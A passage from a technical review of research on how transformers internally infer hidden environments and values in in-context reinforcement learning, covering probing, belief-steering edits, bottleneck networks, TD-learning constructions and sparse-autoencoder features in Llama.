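Brenner and colleagues trained 36 transformers with one or two layers. In all three variants, the transformers predicted about as well as an ideal observer could. The first attention layer spreads its attention almost evenly over the moves so far. Each move contributes a vector for its direction, with left opposite right and up opposite down. Averaging these vectors gives the walker's displacement divided by the time, (x/t, y/t). For example, the moves right, right, up, left put the walker at (1, 1) after four moves, so the average is (¼, ¼).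 Each position in the sequence also contributes its own vector, and the average of these encodes the time, roughly as log t.

Linear probes could read these three numbers from the vector after attention. The vector could still mostly contain other things, so Brenner and colleagues also fitted the reverse map, from the three numbers to the whole vector. It explained 86% to 99% of the variation, which is much stronger evidence than the probes gave. However, they had first averaged the vectors over all paths that reached the same place at the same time, which removes most traces of the path itself. The even attention is therefore better evidence than this score that the network discards the order of the moves.

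The MLP then turns this position into the probabilities of the next move. In the one-layer obstacle networks, linear probes recovered the coordinates much less well after the MLP, in one case explaining only 8% of their variation. Near the output, the probes instead recovered the three numbers that determine the next move almost perfectly. Brenner and colleagues point out that this last result is nearly guaranteed because the network's output is a linear function of its final vectors.

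The similarity score used to compare networks is 1 when two networks arrange the same set of positions and times in the same way, apart from rotation and overall scale. After attention, well-trained networks for different variants scored 0.95 to 0.97, as high as networks for the same variant. Even the one-layer obstacle networks, the most unusual, stayed above 0.72. The score between variant L and the one-layer obstacle networks fell from 0.82 after attention to 0.43 after the MLP. The arrangement after attention looks nearly the same whatever the endpoint or the obstacles, and the MLP adapts it to the task.

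This resembles environment inference followed by action inference, with the next move in place of an action. However, the position corresponds to the query state, the one thing a decision-making transformer receives directly, rather than to the environment. The endpoint and the obstacles stay fixed in variants L and O, and the network learns them in training and stores them in its weights. Each variant had its own network, so no network had to infer which variant it was in. The high similarity means that separate networks learned the same solution, which they could do because they all read the same four moves.

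Variant D does contain something to infer, and its result is slight evidence against an explicit estimate in the first stage. After attention, the vector contains the position and time, which determine the odds of each endpoint, but the odds are a non-linear function of position and time. The shared stage is more like a bandit agent's tally of wins and losses than its posterior over payout rates. The MLP may calculate the endpoint odds and use them to predict the next move, or it may learn the move probabilities directly from position and time.

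Brenner and colleagues' evidence comes from probes, similarity scores and the structure of the attention layer. A patch could test whether the later layers use the position. In variant D, a researcher could take a run at (2, 0) after six moves and change only the x/t part of the vector, so that it encodes (−2, 0). The odds of the two endpoints should then reverse, from 9:1 to 1:9. The probability of moving right should fall from 0.30 to 0.22 and that of moving left should rise from 0.22 to 0.30, while up and down each stay at 0.24. Separating an endpoint estimate from the position would be harder, because in this task the position and time completely determine the estimate.

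### Recurrent networks reach the same loss another way

Brenner and colleagues trained 60 recurrent networks on the same walks. The networks predicted as well as the transformers, except for some of the smallest ones on variant O. Linear probes could recover the position and the next-move quantities from the networks' memory. But position and time explained only 48% to 79% of the variation in that memory, so the memory mixed them with other information.

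A network can therefore predict well without a separate stage for the state of the world. But part of the contrast between the transformer and the recurrent network comes from where researchers can take measurements. In a transformer, they can examine one vector after attention and another after the MLP. A recurrent network's memory has to preserve the past and supply the next output at the same time, so we should expect it to contain both kinds of information.

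### Two automata in a feedback loop

The walker's world has a single state to track. A history of actions and their results comes from two sources, the environment and whoever is acting in it, and a network might represent them together or separately. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, studied this question using five independent three-state sources, with outputs combined into one token. A belief over every combination of states has 3⁵ − 1 = 242 free numbers, while five separate beliefs need only 5 × 2 = 10. About 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the trained transformer's vectors. When the researchers added noise that linked the beliefs, the network still learned a representation with about ten dimensions early in training, although this reduced its accuracy somewhat. With enough noise, the representation later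 expanded to more dimensions.

Those sources ran in parallel, whereas the two sources in *Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) respond to each other. Each is an automaton that receives a symbol, changes its hidden state and emits a symbol, which becomes the other's input. At each step, the transformer receives both symbols as one token and has to predict the next pair.

One might expect an observer's beliefs about the two automata to become entangled, since each constantly influences the other. They don't, because the influence passes entirely through symbols that the observer can see. Call the hidden states r and s. Once the symbols are known, the probability of the first automaton's output depends on r but not on s, and the reverse holds for the second. If the observer's belief starts out as a product, each new pair of symbols multiplies one factor by something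 that involves only r and the other by something that involves only s. It therefore stays a product:

P(r, s | symbols) = P(r | symbols) × P(s | symbols).

(In the full version, s also includes the second automaton's next symbol, which it has already chosen but the observer hasn't yet seen.)

In the main experiment, a three-state automaton interacted with a two-state one. The joint belief has 11 free numbers and the two separate beliefs have 5. By the end of training, linear probes on the last layer of a four-layer transformer recovered both beliefs with an R² of at least 0.992. But with the roles of the automata swapped, probes on the untrained network already reached 0.83 or more, probably because the sequences contained only eight pairs of symbols.

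Separate beliefs need fewer dimensions than a joint belief, and the gap widens as the number of automata grows. When three to five automata passed messages around a ring, as in the game of telephone, the number of dimensions the networks used was within one of what separate beliefs require. With five automata, a joint belief would have needed 124 dimensions to reach the same 95% threshold.

### Changing one agent's belief

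Ehrlich and colleagues then tested whether the network uses the two beliefs separately. They fitted a linear map from both beliefs to the last layer's vector, which gave them a set of directions for each automaton. To edit one belief, they took its value at the same position in another sequence and added the difference between the new and old values along that automaton's directions. The target is the exact next-token distribution that Bayes' rule gives for an observer with the new belief about one automaton and the old belief about the other.

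Editing either belief closed about 98% of the gap between the original output and this target. Moving a belief only part of the way towards the new one produced the prediction for the intermediate belief, even though the network would not normally reach most such beliefs. This is evidence against the network using a table that links each familiar belief to an output.

Steering worked better with directions from this map from beliefs to activations than with directions from ordinary probes, because the probes sometimes relied on small variations in the activations that correlate with the belief but hardly affect the output. A researcher who steered only with probe directions might have wrongly concluded that the network doesn't use the beliefs.

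The method failed in part when one automaton was a source called sns, in which one of the two symbols occurs only on a transition that resets the hidden state. Its partner was again the three-state automaton, mess3:

| Arrangement | Belief edited | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| mess3 first, sns second | mess3 | 74% |
| mess3 first, sns second | sns | 90% |
| sns first, mess3 second | sns | 69% |
| sns first, mess3 second | mess3 | −41% |

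The negative figure means the edit left the output further from the target than no edit. When Ehrlich and colleagues removed the part of the edit that overlapped with the directions for sns, the figure rose to 14%, so the original edit had been disturbing the other belief. But the overlap was no larger than in loops where editing worked, and they have no explanation for the failure.

The successful edits have the usual weakness of late patches, since only a normalisation step and the output map follow them. They show that the two automata contribute separately to the output, but not that the network first forms the beliefs and then computes a prediction from them over several layers. Editing the second layer and checking whether the network predicts the next few tokens correctly would test that more directly.

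### Hiding one agent's symbols

The factorisation depends on the observer seeing everything that the automata exchange. Suppose the first automaton is equally likely to be in state a or b. In state a it sends a 1, which puts the second automaton in state 1, and in state b it sends a 0, which puts the second in state 0. An observer who sees the message knows both states. An observer who doesn't see it should assign probability ½ to each of (a, 1) and (b, 0). The separate beliefs about each automaton are then ½ for every state, but their product gives the impossible pair (a, 0) a probability of ¼.

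Ehrlich and colleagues call this coarse-graining, and tested it on pairs of five-state automata. With both sets of symbols visible, separate beliefs needed 8 dimensions to cover 95% of the variation. With either set hidden, the observer needed a joint belief of about 22 dimensions, even though it received less information. The trained transformers followed the same pattern less exactly, using 16 dimensions on average with both sets visible and 28 or 27 with one hidden. Hiding a set increased the number in all ten comparisons. At a threshold of 80%, there was no consistent difference, so the extra dimensions account for only a small part of the variation.

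### If one automaton is the environment

We can describe a decision-making transformer's history in the same way. The environment receives an action and emits the next state and a reward. The policy that collected the history receives these and emits an action. If the history records everything that passes between them, an observer can keep separate beliefs about the environment, such as where the goal is, and about the policy, such as how far a learner has progressed. The result for automata in feedback makes this separation plausible for transformers trained by algorithm distillation, where tracking both should help predict the learner's actions.

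The separation fails if the policy has private information about the environment. In the earlier example of the prize and the frog, suppose the person choosing a box is equally likely to be an expert who knows where the prize is or a novice who guesses. After the person picks box 1, an observer should assign a probability of 0.75 to the prize being in box 1 and still 0.5 to the person being an expert. If these beliefs were independent, the probability that the person is an expert and the prize is in box 2 would be 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, but it is actually zero, because an expert would have picked box 2. The compliance condition rules out this kind of dependence between the policy and the environment.

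Ehrlich and colleagues also proved that any process with two streams of symbols, including this one, can be described as two automata in feedback. But the hidden states in that description need not correspond to the prize's location and the person's skill. Finding two separable beliefs in a network therefore doesn't establish that one is about the environment and the other about the policy. It is an open question which description a transformer learns when several are available.

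Even a clean separation between beliefs about two agents would differ from the two-step account. Those beliefs contribute to the prediction in parallel, so a successful edit changes one contribution and leaves the other alone. In the two-step account, action inference follows environment inference, so changing the estimate of the environment should change the action. But if a network predicts a compliant demonstrator, the edit should leave the predicted action unchanged, because the demonstrator responds to the history and not to the hidden environment. In a decision-pretrained transformer, an unchanged action would mean that the choice of action does not depend on the estimate.

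A single network could show both patterns. A researcher could train a transformer on compliant histories with three outputs: the reward for each action, the demonstrator's next action and the best action. The researcher would then replace the network's estimate of the environment, in a middle layer, with the estimate from another run. The predicted rewards should change to suit the new environment, and the demonstrator's predicted action should stay the same. If the predicted best action changed along with the rewards in many different query states, the network would be using its estimate of the environment to choose actions. If only the predicted rewards changed, the network would have a separable estimate that causally affected its reward predictions but not its choice of action.

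## Building the separation in by design

In all the networks discussed so far, training determined whether the network estimated the environment from the history before producing its output. A researcher can also build a network that can use the history only by forming such an estimate. If this network performs poorly even though its estimate is good, it lacks something else it needs. If a test for separate environment and action inference doesn't detect the two steps in this network, the test is probably at fault.

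### A bottleneck between the examples and the query

The most thorough experiment of this kind uses transformers trained only to predict. In *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?* (2024), Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues gave each network usually 16 to 128 example pairs of x and y, all produced by one hidden rule. The network then had to predict the y for a new x, called the query. In linear regression, the rule is a straight line. The numbers that define the rule, called the task latent, correspond to the hidden environment.

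The standard network was an eight-layer transformer whose query token could attend to every example. In the bottleneck network, a four-layer transformer received only the examples and output a single vector of fixed size. A second network, either another four-layer transformer or an MLP, received this vector and the query and predicted y. The examples can therefore affect the prediction only through the vector, and the same vector has to work for every query. Mittal and colleagues matched the number of parameters in the two designs.

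The tasks included fitting lines, sums of sine waves and small random neural networks, and sorting points into two classes. Three others were closer to reasoning problems:

- Raven's Progressive Matrices, a pattern puzzle from IQ tests.
- Alchemy, in which hidden rules determine how potions change stones.
- Gene targeting, in which the network predicts gene activity in cells after an experiment has targeted one or two unnamed genes.

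To test the networks outside their training distribution, Mittal and colleagues drew the regression and classification queries from a distribution three times as wide. For the three reasoning tasks, they used new combinations of familiar parts. In Alchemy, for example, they kept 100,000 of the 167,424 possible environments for testing.

The bottleneck gave no significant benefit. They had expected it to help here because a standard transformer can predict y by comparing the query with nearby examples, which fails when there are none, while a network that has found the line can extend it. On familiar distributions, all the networks predicted accurately, and the standard one was slightly better. On the wider regression queries, all the networks did much worse, though the standard one's accuracy fell slightly less. On classification and the reasoning tasks, all the networks generalised fairly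 well and about equally.

### A good estimate, badly used

Either the vector did not contain the latent, or the second network did not use it properly. To test the first possibility, Mittal and colleagues added a training loss that pushed the vector to encode the true latent. This made no difference except for a small gain on Raven's matrices. In most tasks, linear probes could also read the latent accurately from the vectors of networks trained without this loss. The exceptions were the random neural networks and some of the classification tasks, where the examples leave the latent uncertain.

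As a baseline, they fitted linear decoders to the raw examples. For sine waves, the baseline's mean squared error was 0.33, the same as always guessing the average, since the amplitudes were uniform between −1 and 1. For lines it was 0.49, which would fit a decoder that recovers a line's height, roughly an average of the y values, but not its slope, which depends on products of x and y. The first part of the network had therefore done real computation on the examples.

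In the next experiment, bottleneck networks were trained with the known correct function in place of their second part. For linear regression, a linear map converted the vector into the line's weights, which were multiplied by x to give the prediction. This change substantially improved performance outside the training distribution and solved most of the tasks tested, so the main error was in the second part.

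The MLP version has to multiply x by the slope to extend a line, which is probably part of the problem. This kind of MLP computes a function made of linear pieces, and once x is far enough outside the training range, the output changes with x at the same rate whatever slope the vector encodes, even if the estimate is perfect.

In the replacement test, Mittal and colleagues retrained the first part together with the correct function, so it may have learned a better estimate than the original network had. A cleaner test would freeze the original first part and fit only the linear map. The probes were accurate, so such a test would be unlikely to reverse the result.

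Nonlinear regression was the exception, where even the correct function performed poorly. Mittal and colleagues suspect that the latent, the full set of weights of a network with 64 hidden units, is too hard to infer. There are at least 192 weights and at most 128 examples, so many sets of weights fit equally well. A standard transformer can still make reasonable predictions by comparing examples, without choosing one of these sets. Requiring an explicit estimate hurts performance when the environment is too detailed to infer from the history.

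The bottleneck also hurt performance when the latent was simple. On larger linear regression problems, with 50 to 250 input dimensions, the standard transformer reliably outperformed the bottleneck network unless that network had the correct function.

Separating task inference from execution can help a model learn a new task that reuses parts of old ones. *Separating the what and how of compositional computation to enable reuse* (2025) combines a recurrent network with a separate model that infers the task. The researchers trained this system on three tasks built from stages such as watching a stimulus, remembering it and responding. They then froze the recurrent network and updated only the task model on a fourth task that combined these stages in a new way. Accuracy reached about 83% within 40 trials because the recurrent network could already carry out each stage.

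### Giving a policy a belief about rewards

Dippel, Lisitsa and Peng (2025), in *Heuristic Transformer*, added an explicit belief to a DPT. They trained the system in two phases. In the first, a variational autoencoder learned to compress a history into a short random vector m, with 10 numbers in Dark Room. Its encoder turns each transition into a Gaussian distribution over m and pools the results. Its decoder then predicts the reward of each transition from m, the states and the action. Training maximises

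E[log P(rewards | m)] − KL(belief over m ‖ prior over m).

The first term is higher when the decoder reconstructs the rewards well. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the belief has moved from the prior.

In the second phase, a transformer learned to predict the best action from the query state, m and the raw history, so m is not a bottleneck. The belief covers only rewards, which is reasonable in Dark Room because only the goal changes. But a Gaussian is a restrictive way to represent that belief. After a walk that did not find the goal, the true posterior is spread over all the unvisited squares, which a Gaussian may fit poorly.

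Dippel and colleagues compared the Heuristic Transformer with an ordinary DPT and with the Goal-Focused Transformer, which uses prior knowledge of the environment to add hints about the goal to the history. In Dark Room, the Heuristic Transformer learned faster and collected more reward than both, especially in early episodes. The difference was larger in a 40 × 40 version with 1,600 possible goals and histories of 400 steps, where 88% of the training histories contained no reward. The DPT failed to solve this version, while the Heuristic Transformer improved steadily. The Heuristic Transformer also outperformed the DPT in a navigation task with camera images and when 20% or 40% of moves went in the wrong direction. On five-armed bandits, it was only slightly better than the DPT.

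These gains fit the idea that an explicit estimate helps, but the Heuristic Transformer also beat the DPT when there was no hidden environment to infer. Dippel and colleagues found that it scored 5% to 15% more on four simulated robots, each with fixed dynamics and rewards (3,565 against 3,099 for a two-legged walker, for example). The additional network may have helped by providing more processing. The training data also came from two different algorithms, so m might have helped the policy tell which one had produced a history. A fair comparison in Dark Room would give the DPT an extra encoder of the same size, trained only to help predict actions.

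When they instead trained one transformer to predict both rewards and actions, it performed worse in Dark Room than the two-phase system. As with Mittal and colleagues' additional loss, training a network to represent the right quantity did not ensure it acted well, but the result might also depend on how they weighted the two objectives.

Dippel and colleagues measured returns, so their results don't establish how the policy uses m. A researcher could test this by giving the policy the belief m from one goal and the history from another. If the agent headed for the goal in m, the policy would be relying on m, but if it headed for the goal in the history, m would be at most a supplement.

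### One network to infer and another to explore

Russo, Welch and Pacchiano (2025), in *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration*, studied agents that have to identify a hidden fact, such as which arm has the highest average reward, using few queries. Their system, ICPE, has two networks, both transformers in most experiments. The inference network learns to predict the correct hypothesis from the history, with the same cross-entropy loss as a DPT, so its ideal output is the posterior. The query network learns by reinforcement learning to choose what to try next. When the number of queries is fixed, its reward is the highest probability the inference network gives to any hypothesis at the end. In the other setting, each query is penalized, and the network can stop when it has enough evidence.

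ICPE's inference and query networks both read the raw history, and the query network never receives the posterior, so the two steps are not separated in the way ICPE's description suggests. The inference network provides the training reward and the final answer, but after training, changing its output would not change any query. The query network may do its own inference internally or none at all.

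The design still helps separate errors of inference from errors of action, because Russo and colleagues also paired the same inference network with simpler rules for choosing queries. One rule, I-DPT, always tries the arm most likely to be best. Another, I-IDS, chooses the query with the highest expected information gain from the next observation.

I-DPT can fail even with a perfect posterior. Suppose a bandit has 20 arms with fixed payouts drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the first pull pays 0.9. That arm is the best with probability 0.9¹⁹, or 0.14, while each of the other 19 has a 0.05 probability of being best. I-DPT therefore pulls the first arm in all 20 rounds and learns nothing after the first. Its answer has a 14% chance of being right, whereas pulling each arm once would have identified the best arm with certainty.

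In Russo and colleagues' experiments with such bandits, ICPE learned to pull nearly every arm once and almost always found the best one. The baselines, including I-DPT, got sharply worse as the number of arms grew. The comparison is somewhat confounded because the inference network was trained on histories produced by ICPE, and the other rules produce different ones. The network may therefore also give wrong posteriors after twenty identical pulls.

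I-IDS fails when the agent needs to plan ahead. In one family of bandits, some arms are never the best choice, but their rewards indicate which arm to try next. In an example with ten arms numbered from 0, ICPE pulled arm 0 and got a reward of 0.4, which meant it should try arm 4 next. Arm 4 gave 0.9, which meant that arm 9 was best, so ICPE stopped without pulling it. I-IDS undervalues the first pull because it counts only the information from that pull, not the information from the second pull it makes possible. With the same inference network, I-IDS needed more queries than ICPE in these bandits.

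ICPE also learned binary search. When each query revealed only whether the target was higher or lower, it always found the target among 256 possibilities in at most 8 queries. On bandits with noisy rewards, it remained about 90% accurate when the test environments came from a different distribution.

In the Magic Room task, the agent has to choose the right door out of four, using two clues in the room that together reveal which it is. ICPE chose correctly about 95% of the time. It consistently chose the right door after finding both clues, so the errors came from leaving with incomplete evidence. Training allowed a 5% error rate in exchange for speed, so some of these early exits may have been worthwhile.

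The results were mixed on bandits where pulling one arm can also reveal the rewards of others. The table gives the probability of identifying the best arm, for ICPE and the best baseline in each case:

| Links between arms | 5 arms, ICPE | 5 arms, best baseline | 10 arms, ICPE | 10 arms, best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| All connected | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
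| Ring | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.62 |

The best baseline on the ten-arm ring chose its queries at random. Russo and colleagues suggest that, over 50 rounds, ICPE has trouble learning which early queries led to success. That would be an error in the query network. But the baselines used a standard statistical estimate for their final answers, so the inference network could also be responsible. Giving the inference network the histories from random queries would help locate the error. If it identified the best arm at least 62% of the time, the choice of queries would be the more likely problem.

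### Using these networks to check the tests

A positive control is a case where a test should succeed because the researcher already knows the answer. Mittal and colleagues' bottleneck network is close to a positive control for interchange interventions, which they ran in Alchemy. They paired environments that differed in one part of the hidden rules, such as what each potion does. They used distributed alignment search to find ten directions in the vector for that part, and swapped them between runs. The prediction should then follow the new rule for every stone and potion.

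Some predictions are the same under both rules, so the score was corrected for this. For example, if 60% of answers should stay the same and the swap gives the right answer 90% of the time, the corrected score is (0.9 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.75. On pairs of environments not used to find the directions, swaps in the bottleneck gave correct predictions, but the same method failed in the standard transformer.

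The search's success in the bottleneck network makes its failure in the standard transformer more informative, because it shows that the method can work on this task. But the bottleneck network was an easier case, because the researchers knew that one vector held everything the examples contributed. A standard transformer could spread its estimate over many tokens and layers, where a search for ten directions in one place would miss it. A harder control would search the layers before the bottleneck, where the estimate is still forming across the example tokens.

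The two networks also predicted about equally well, so good performance from a network with a built-in estimate is not evidence that an unconstrained transformer forms one. A bottleneck network's success on the test validates the test but does not show how the standard transformer works.

For networks that act, neither of the 2025 designs is a full positive control. In ICPE, the posterior has no effect on the queries, and in the Heuristic Transformer, the policy can bypass the belief by using the raw history. Without the raw history, the Heuristic Transformer's policy would have to find the goal using only the belief m and the query state. A researcher could then replace the m for one goal with the m for another and check the agent's move from every square. If the agent always headed for the new goal, the researcher could apply the same test to an ordinary DPT with more confidence.

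Even with this control, the network may not represent the goal's location. The bottleneck forces the network to summarise the history before it receives the query, but that summary could list the best move from each square, much like the tags in Fang and Rajan's tree maze. A researcher could distinguish the two by training the policy on rooms with many different walls and adding a wall after the network has formed m. The goal's location would still be correct, but a list of moves for the open room would send the agent into the wall.

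The unmodified Heuristic Transformer would be a useful intermediate case, because it has an explicit estimate and a second route from the history to the action. A researcher could train a series of such policies, each with access to more of the raw history than the last, and run the same swaps on each. This would show how much a policy can rely on the second route before the test stops detecting the estimate.

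## Whether good decisions require inferring the environment

A bottleneck forces a network to summarise its environment before it acts, but an agent can also choose well without estimating the environment. It can learn the value of each state or action, meaning the reward that tends to follow it, and take the action with the highest value. A transformer that learned values directly from the history would not have to estimate the hidden environment first. The Bayes-optimal decision function specifies only the output, so it doesn't determine whether a transformer has to make that estimate.

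In a bandit with independent arms, the accounts are the same because an arm's value is its average payout, and the hidden environment consists only of those averages. The accounts differ only when actions have delayed consequences. In a maze, for example, the environment is the layout and the reward's location, while the value of a square also depends on how the agent moves.

### Learning values one step at a time

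Temporal-difference learning (TD learning) is the value-update rule from the discussion of mazes. Each update changes V(s) by a fraction of the TD error:

r + γV(s′) − V(s).

Suppose that in each episode an agent walks from a corridor into a room, which earns no reward, and then leaves the room, which earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Let γ be 0.9, let both values start at 0, and let each update correct half the error. In the first episode, the room's value rises to 0.5. The corridor's value stays at 0, because the room's value was still 0 when the agent entered it. In the second episode, the corridor's error is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so its value rises to 0.225.

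| Walks completed | Corridor's value | Room's value | Corridor's next error | Room's next error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.875 | 0.34 | 0.125 |
| Very many | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The agent learns the right values but keeps no record that the corridor leads to the room. The corridor would have the same value if it led straight to an exit worth 0.9.

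### A transformer that computes values layer by layer

*Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Blaser and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer can run this algorithm in a single forward pass, with one update per layer. The network takes a query state and a history produced by a fixed policy, and outputs the state's value under that policy. It does not choose actions. It uses linear attention, which omits the softmax that normally turns attention scores into weights that sum to 1.

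Each transition is one token with three parts: a feature vector φ for the state, the discounted feature vector of the next state, and the reward. The value of a state is w·φ for some weight vector w. Each layer carries out the update

w ← w + (α/n) Σⱼ [Rⱼ₊₁ + γ w·φⱼ₊₁ − w·φⱼ] φⱼ,

which adds up the TD errors of all n transitions in the history.

The vector w does not appear anywhere in the activations. Each layer changes only the slot that held the reward. Attention compares the states in a token with the starting states of all the transitions and uses these similarities to weight what it adds to that token's slot. As a result, each transition's slot always contains its TD error under the current values, and the query token's slot contains the negative of the query state's value. With one token for each step of the corridor example and α/n set to 0.5, the slots take the values in the last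 two columns of the table, one row per layer.

In the example, the reward takes one layer to affect the room's value and a second to affect the corridor's. If every state has its own separate feature, each layer can pass a reward back only one step, so a three-layer network can pass it back only three. Fang and Rajan's tree mazes have rewards up to six corridors from the root, so this form of TD learning could not have solved them, regardless of what the search for value signals found.

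Wang and colleagues also trained such a three-layer network with shared weights on random versions of Boyan's chain, a standard test problem for reinforcement-learning algorithms. They trained its value for each state to agree with the next reward plus its discounted value for the next state. On average over 30 runs, the weights after 4,000 chains closely matched the construction, apart from overall scale. No constraint had pushed any weight towards zero, and the architecture could also have implemented a rival algorithm, residual gradient. TD learning did not emerge when the chain's dynamics, or the features of its states, were the same in every task, so variety in training seems to matter here, as it did for the Markov chains.

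The mathematical explanation is still partial. Wang and colleagues proved, for one layer, that once the weights enter a family that includes the TD solution, the expected training updates keep them there, but they did not prove that training reaches this family. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead shows that the TD weights are one global minimum of a training loss for a transformer that repeats the same layer, in the limit of infinitely many repetitions. *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (2026) proves a similar result for a finite set of training histories, as the number of update steps grows.

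The loss in the 2025 proof is zero whenever the network's values are exactly right. A network that estimated the transition probabilities and then solved for the values would reach the same minimum, if its architecture allowed it. These theorems make TD learning a plausible outcome of training, but they don't show that it is the only one.

### An estimated environment inside the attention pattern

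In *Beyond Linear Attention*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) extended the construction to ordinary softmax attention. The update for a state is a weighted average of the TD errors in the history, with more weight on transitions that start from similar states. They proved that the error in the values shrinks by a constant factor with each layer, down to a floor that scales roughly as the inverse square root of the history's length.

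The proof requires very sharp attention. When γ is 0.9, each state must place more than 95% of its attention on transitions that start from that state. In the trained networks, the correct signs for the three parts of the TD error (plus for the reward, plus for the next value, minus for the current value) began to appear only after attention had become fairly sharp.

When attention is perfectly sharp, the equations of Xie and colleagues reduce to

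v ← r + γP̂v,

where v lists the values of all the states, r lists their rewards, and P̂(s, s′) is the share of visits to s that led straight to s′. P̂ is an estimate of the transition table. A planner with an estimated model of the environment would evaluate a policy by repeating exactly this calculation.

A transformer that learns values by reprocessing its whole history uses an estimate of the environment's dynamics. The estimate exists only in the attention pattern, as weights that link each state to the transitions that left it. No vector in the residual stream encodes it, so a probe there could miss it and patching would have no such vector to replace. The usual contrast between learning values and learning a model leaves out this middle case.

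### From evaluating a policy to improving one

The values in these constructions are those of the policy that collected the history, which may be a poor one. Suppose a short path to the goal runs along a cliff. A random walker often falls off, so the path has a low value under that policy, although a careful agent should take it. A DPT learns from the best actions, so simple policy evaluation would lead it to the wrong choice here.

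Liang and Lai (2026) closed part of this gap in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, using two classical algorithms, SARSA and actor-critic. SARSA learns a value q(s, a) for each state-action pair by moving it towards r + γq(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent took next. The agent usually takes the action with the highest value, then updates its values from the new experience, so its policy and values improve together. Actor-critic methods keep separate weights for the policy and the values, and use the TD error to adjust both.

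A single block of linear attention can carry out one update of either algorithm. It takes a window of recent transitions and the agent's current weights as input, and outputs the new weights. Liang and Lai trained the block to match the update from the classical algorithm, which they call the teacher.

They also proved that this training converges to a correct solution exponentially fast if the block's parameters start close enough to one and gradient descent takes infinitely small steps. The proof assumes that features and rewards are bounded and that the training tasks are varied enough to exercise every component of the agent's weights, the transitions and the TD errors. It also assumes that errors in the block's two weight matrices don't cancel each other out. The proof applies only to linear attention.

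In the experiments, each environment had nine states, four actions, and random transitions and rewards. Training on 5,000 of them brought the relevant parameters to a cosine similarity of 1.000 with the theoretical solution. On 100 new environments, the agents' returns closely followed the teacher's and came near those of the best possible policy. With its parameters frozen, the SARSA block also found the shortest safe path in a cliff-walking task unlike its training environments. Among other kinds of attention, two heads with a ReLU in place of the softmax matched the teacher, but a single softmax head did not. The actor-critic block relied on a precomputed gradient term in its input, and no longer recovered the exact policy update when Liang and Lai replaced that term with raw features.

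A network trained to reproduce SARSA updates can be expected to learn SARSA, and this result is little evidence about what a network trained on best actions would learn. The complete loop of acting and updating is more informative. The SARSA agent carries over only its current state and 36 weights from one window of 20 steps to the next, whereas each environment's transition table has 9 × 4 × 8 = 288 free numbers. An agent can therefore learn to act well in a new environment while storing far fewer numbers than it would need to describe that environment.

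### Features like TD errors in a language model

The constructions show what transformers can do. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a transformer trained for something else does anything similar. It studies Llama 3 70B, an older model that was trained to predict text and is far less capable than current ones.

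In their main task, Llama first chose left or right, which led to one of two states without any reward. It then chose left or right again, and this choice determined the reward. Each run had 30 episodes, with random actions in the first seven. Llama often learned the best policy, while the smaller 8B version stayed near chance. A Q-learning model, which updates action values towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, fitted Llama's choices better than a version that considered only immediate rewards. (The negative log-likelihoods were 2,729 and 2,864, where lower is better.)

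Demircan and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on each of the model's 80 blocks and looked for features that correlated with the Q-learner's values and TD errors. They then switched off the closest matches to the TD errors. They also used two other tasks:

| Task | Correlation with TD errors | Effect of switching off the matching features |
|---|---|---|
| Choose twice for a reward | 0.58 | Llama earned significantly less |
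| Predict the moves of a Q-learner on a 5 × 5 grid | 0.75 or more, for each of four features | Predictions became significantly worse |
| Predict a random walk on a 15-node graph | 0.60 | Accuracy fell from 24.3% to 18.9% |

In the first task, setting the feature to a strongly negative number also weakened later features' correlations with the values and the TD errors. On the grid, Llama predicted the same moves less well when the rewards in the prompt were random, so it was using the rewards and not just copying sequences of moves.

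A correlation of 0.58 means that the feature accounts for about a third of the variance in the TD error. The feature was also chosen as the best match among all the features in all the blocks, and choosing from so many will produce some correlation by chance. The interventions are stronger evidence. As controls, the researchers switched off the features with the lowest correlations, which made little difference. But switching off a feature that is hardly active during the task would have little effect whatever the feature represents, so controls matched for activity would have been more convincing.

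Even a real error signal wouldn't rule out a model of the environment, because an agent that plans with such a model also has prediction errors when a reward isn't what it expected. In some runs, Demircan and colleagues changed the rewards or the transitions halfway through, and the feature jumped at the change, as either a TD error or a planner's prediction error would.

The graph task has no rewards. The researchers compared Llama's features on this task with the successor representation, a table M in which M(s, s′) is the expected number of future visits to s′ from s, with later visits weighted less. An agent can learn this table with TD updates. Llama's features correlated better with the successor representation (0.62) than with the plain transition table (0.49), and much better with the successor representation's TD errors (0.60) than with a measure of how surprising each step was under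 the transition table (0.18).

The first of these comparisons may not require TD learning. Averaging each word's vector with its neighbours' vectors, which reproduced a grid earlier without any language model, also blends information from places several steps apart if it happens repeatedly, and the successor representation does the same. The large gap between the two error signals is harder to explain this way. But the successor representation is itself a kind of environment model. It summarises where the agent will go, separately from what it will earn, and combining it with the rewards gives the values:

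V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) r(s′).

If Llama does learn such a table, the study is evidence for something in between the two accounts.

### What an agent's choices reveal about its environment

A separate line of theory argues that capable agents can't avoid learning about their environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that receives a goal as part of its input. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach this state, then that one", or a choice between such sequences, and its depth is the number of subgoals in a row. They assume that

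- the environment has finitely many states, which the agent observes fully, and its dynamics never change,
- the agent can get from any state to any other,
- the agent has at least two actions and always makes the same choice in the same situation,
- for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

Their conclusion is that the agent's choices alone determine the probability P of every transition, with an error of at most

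√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

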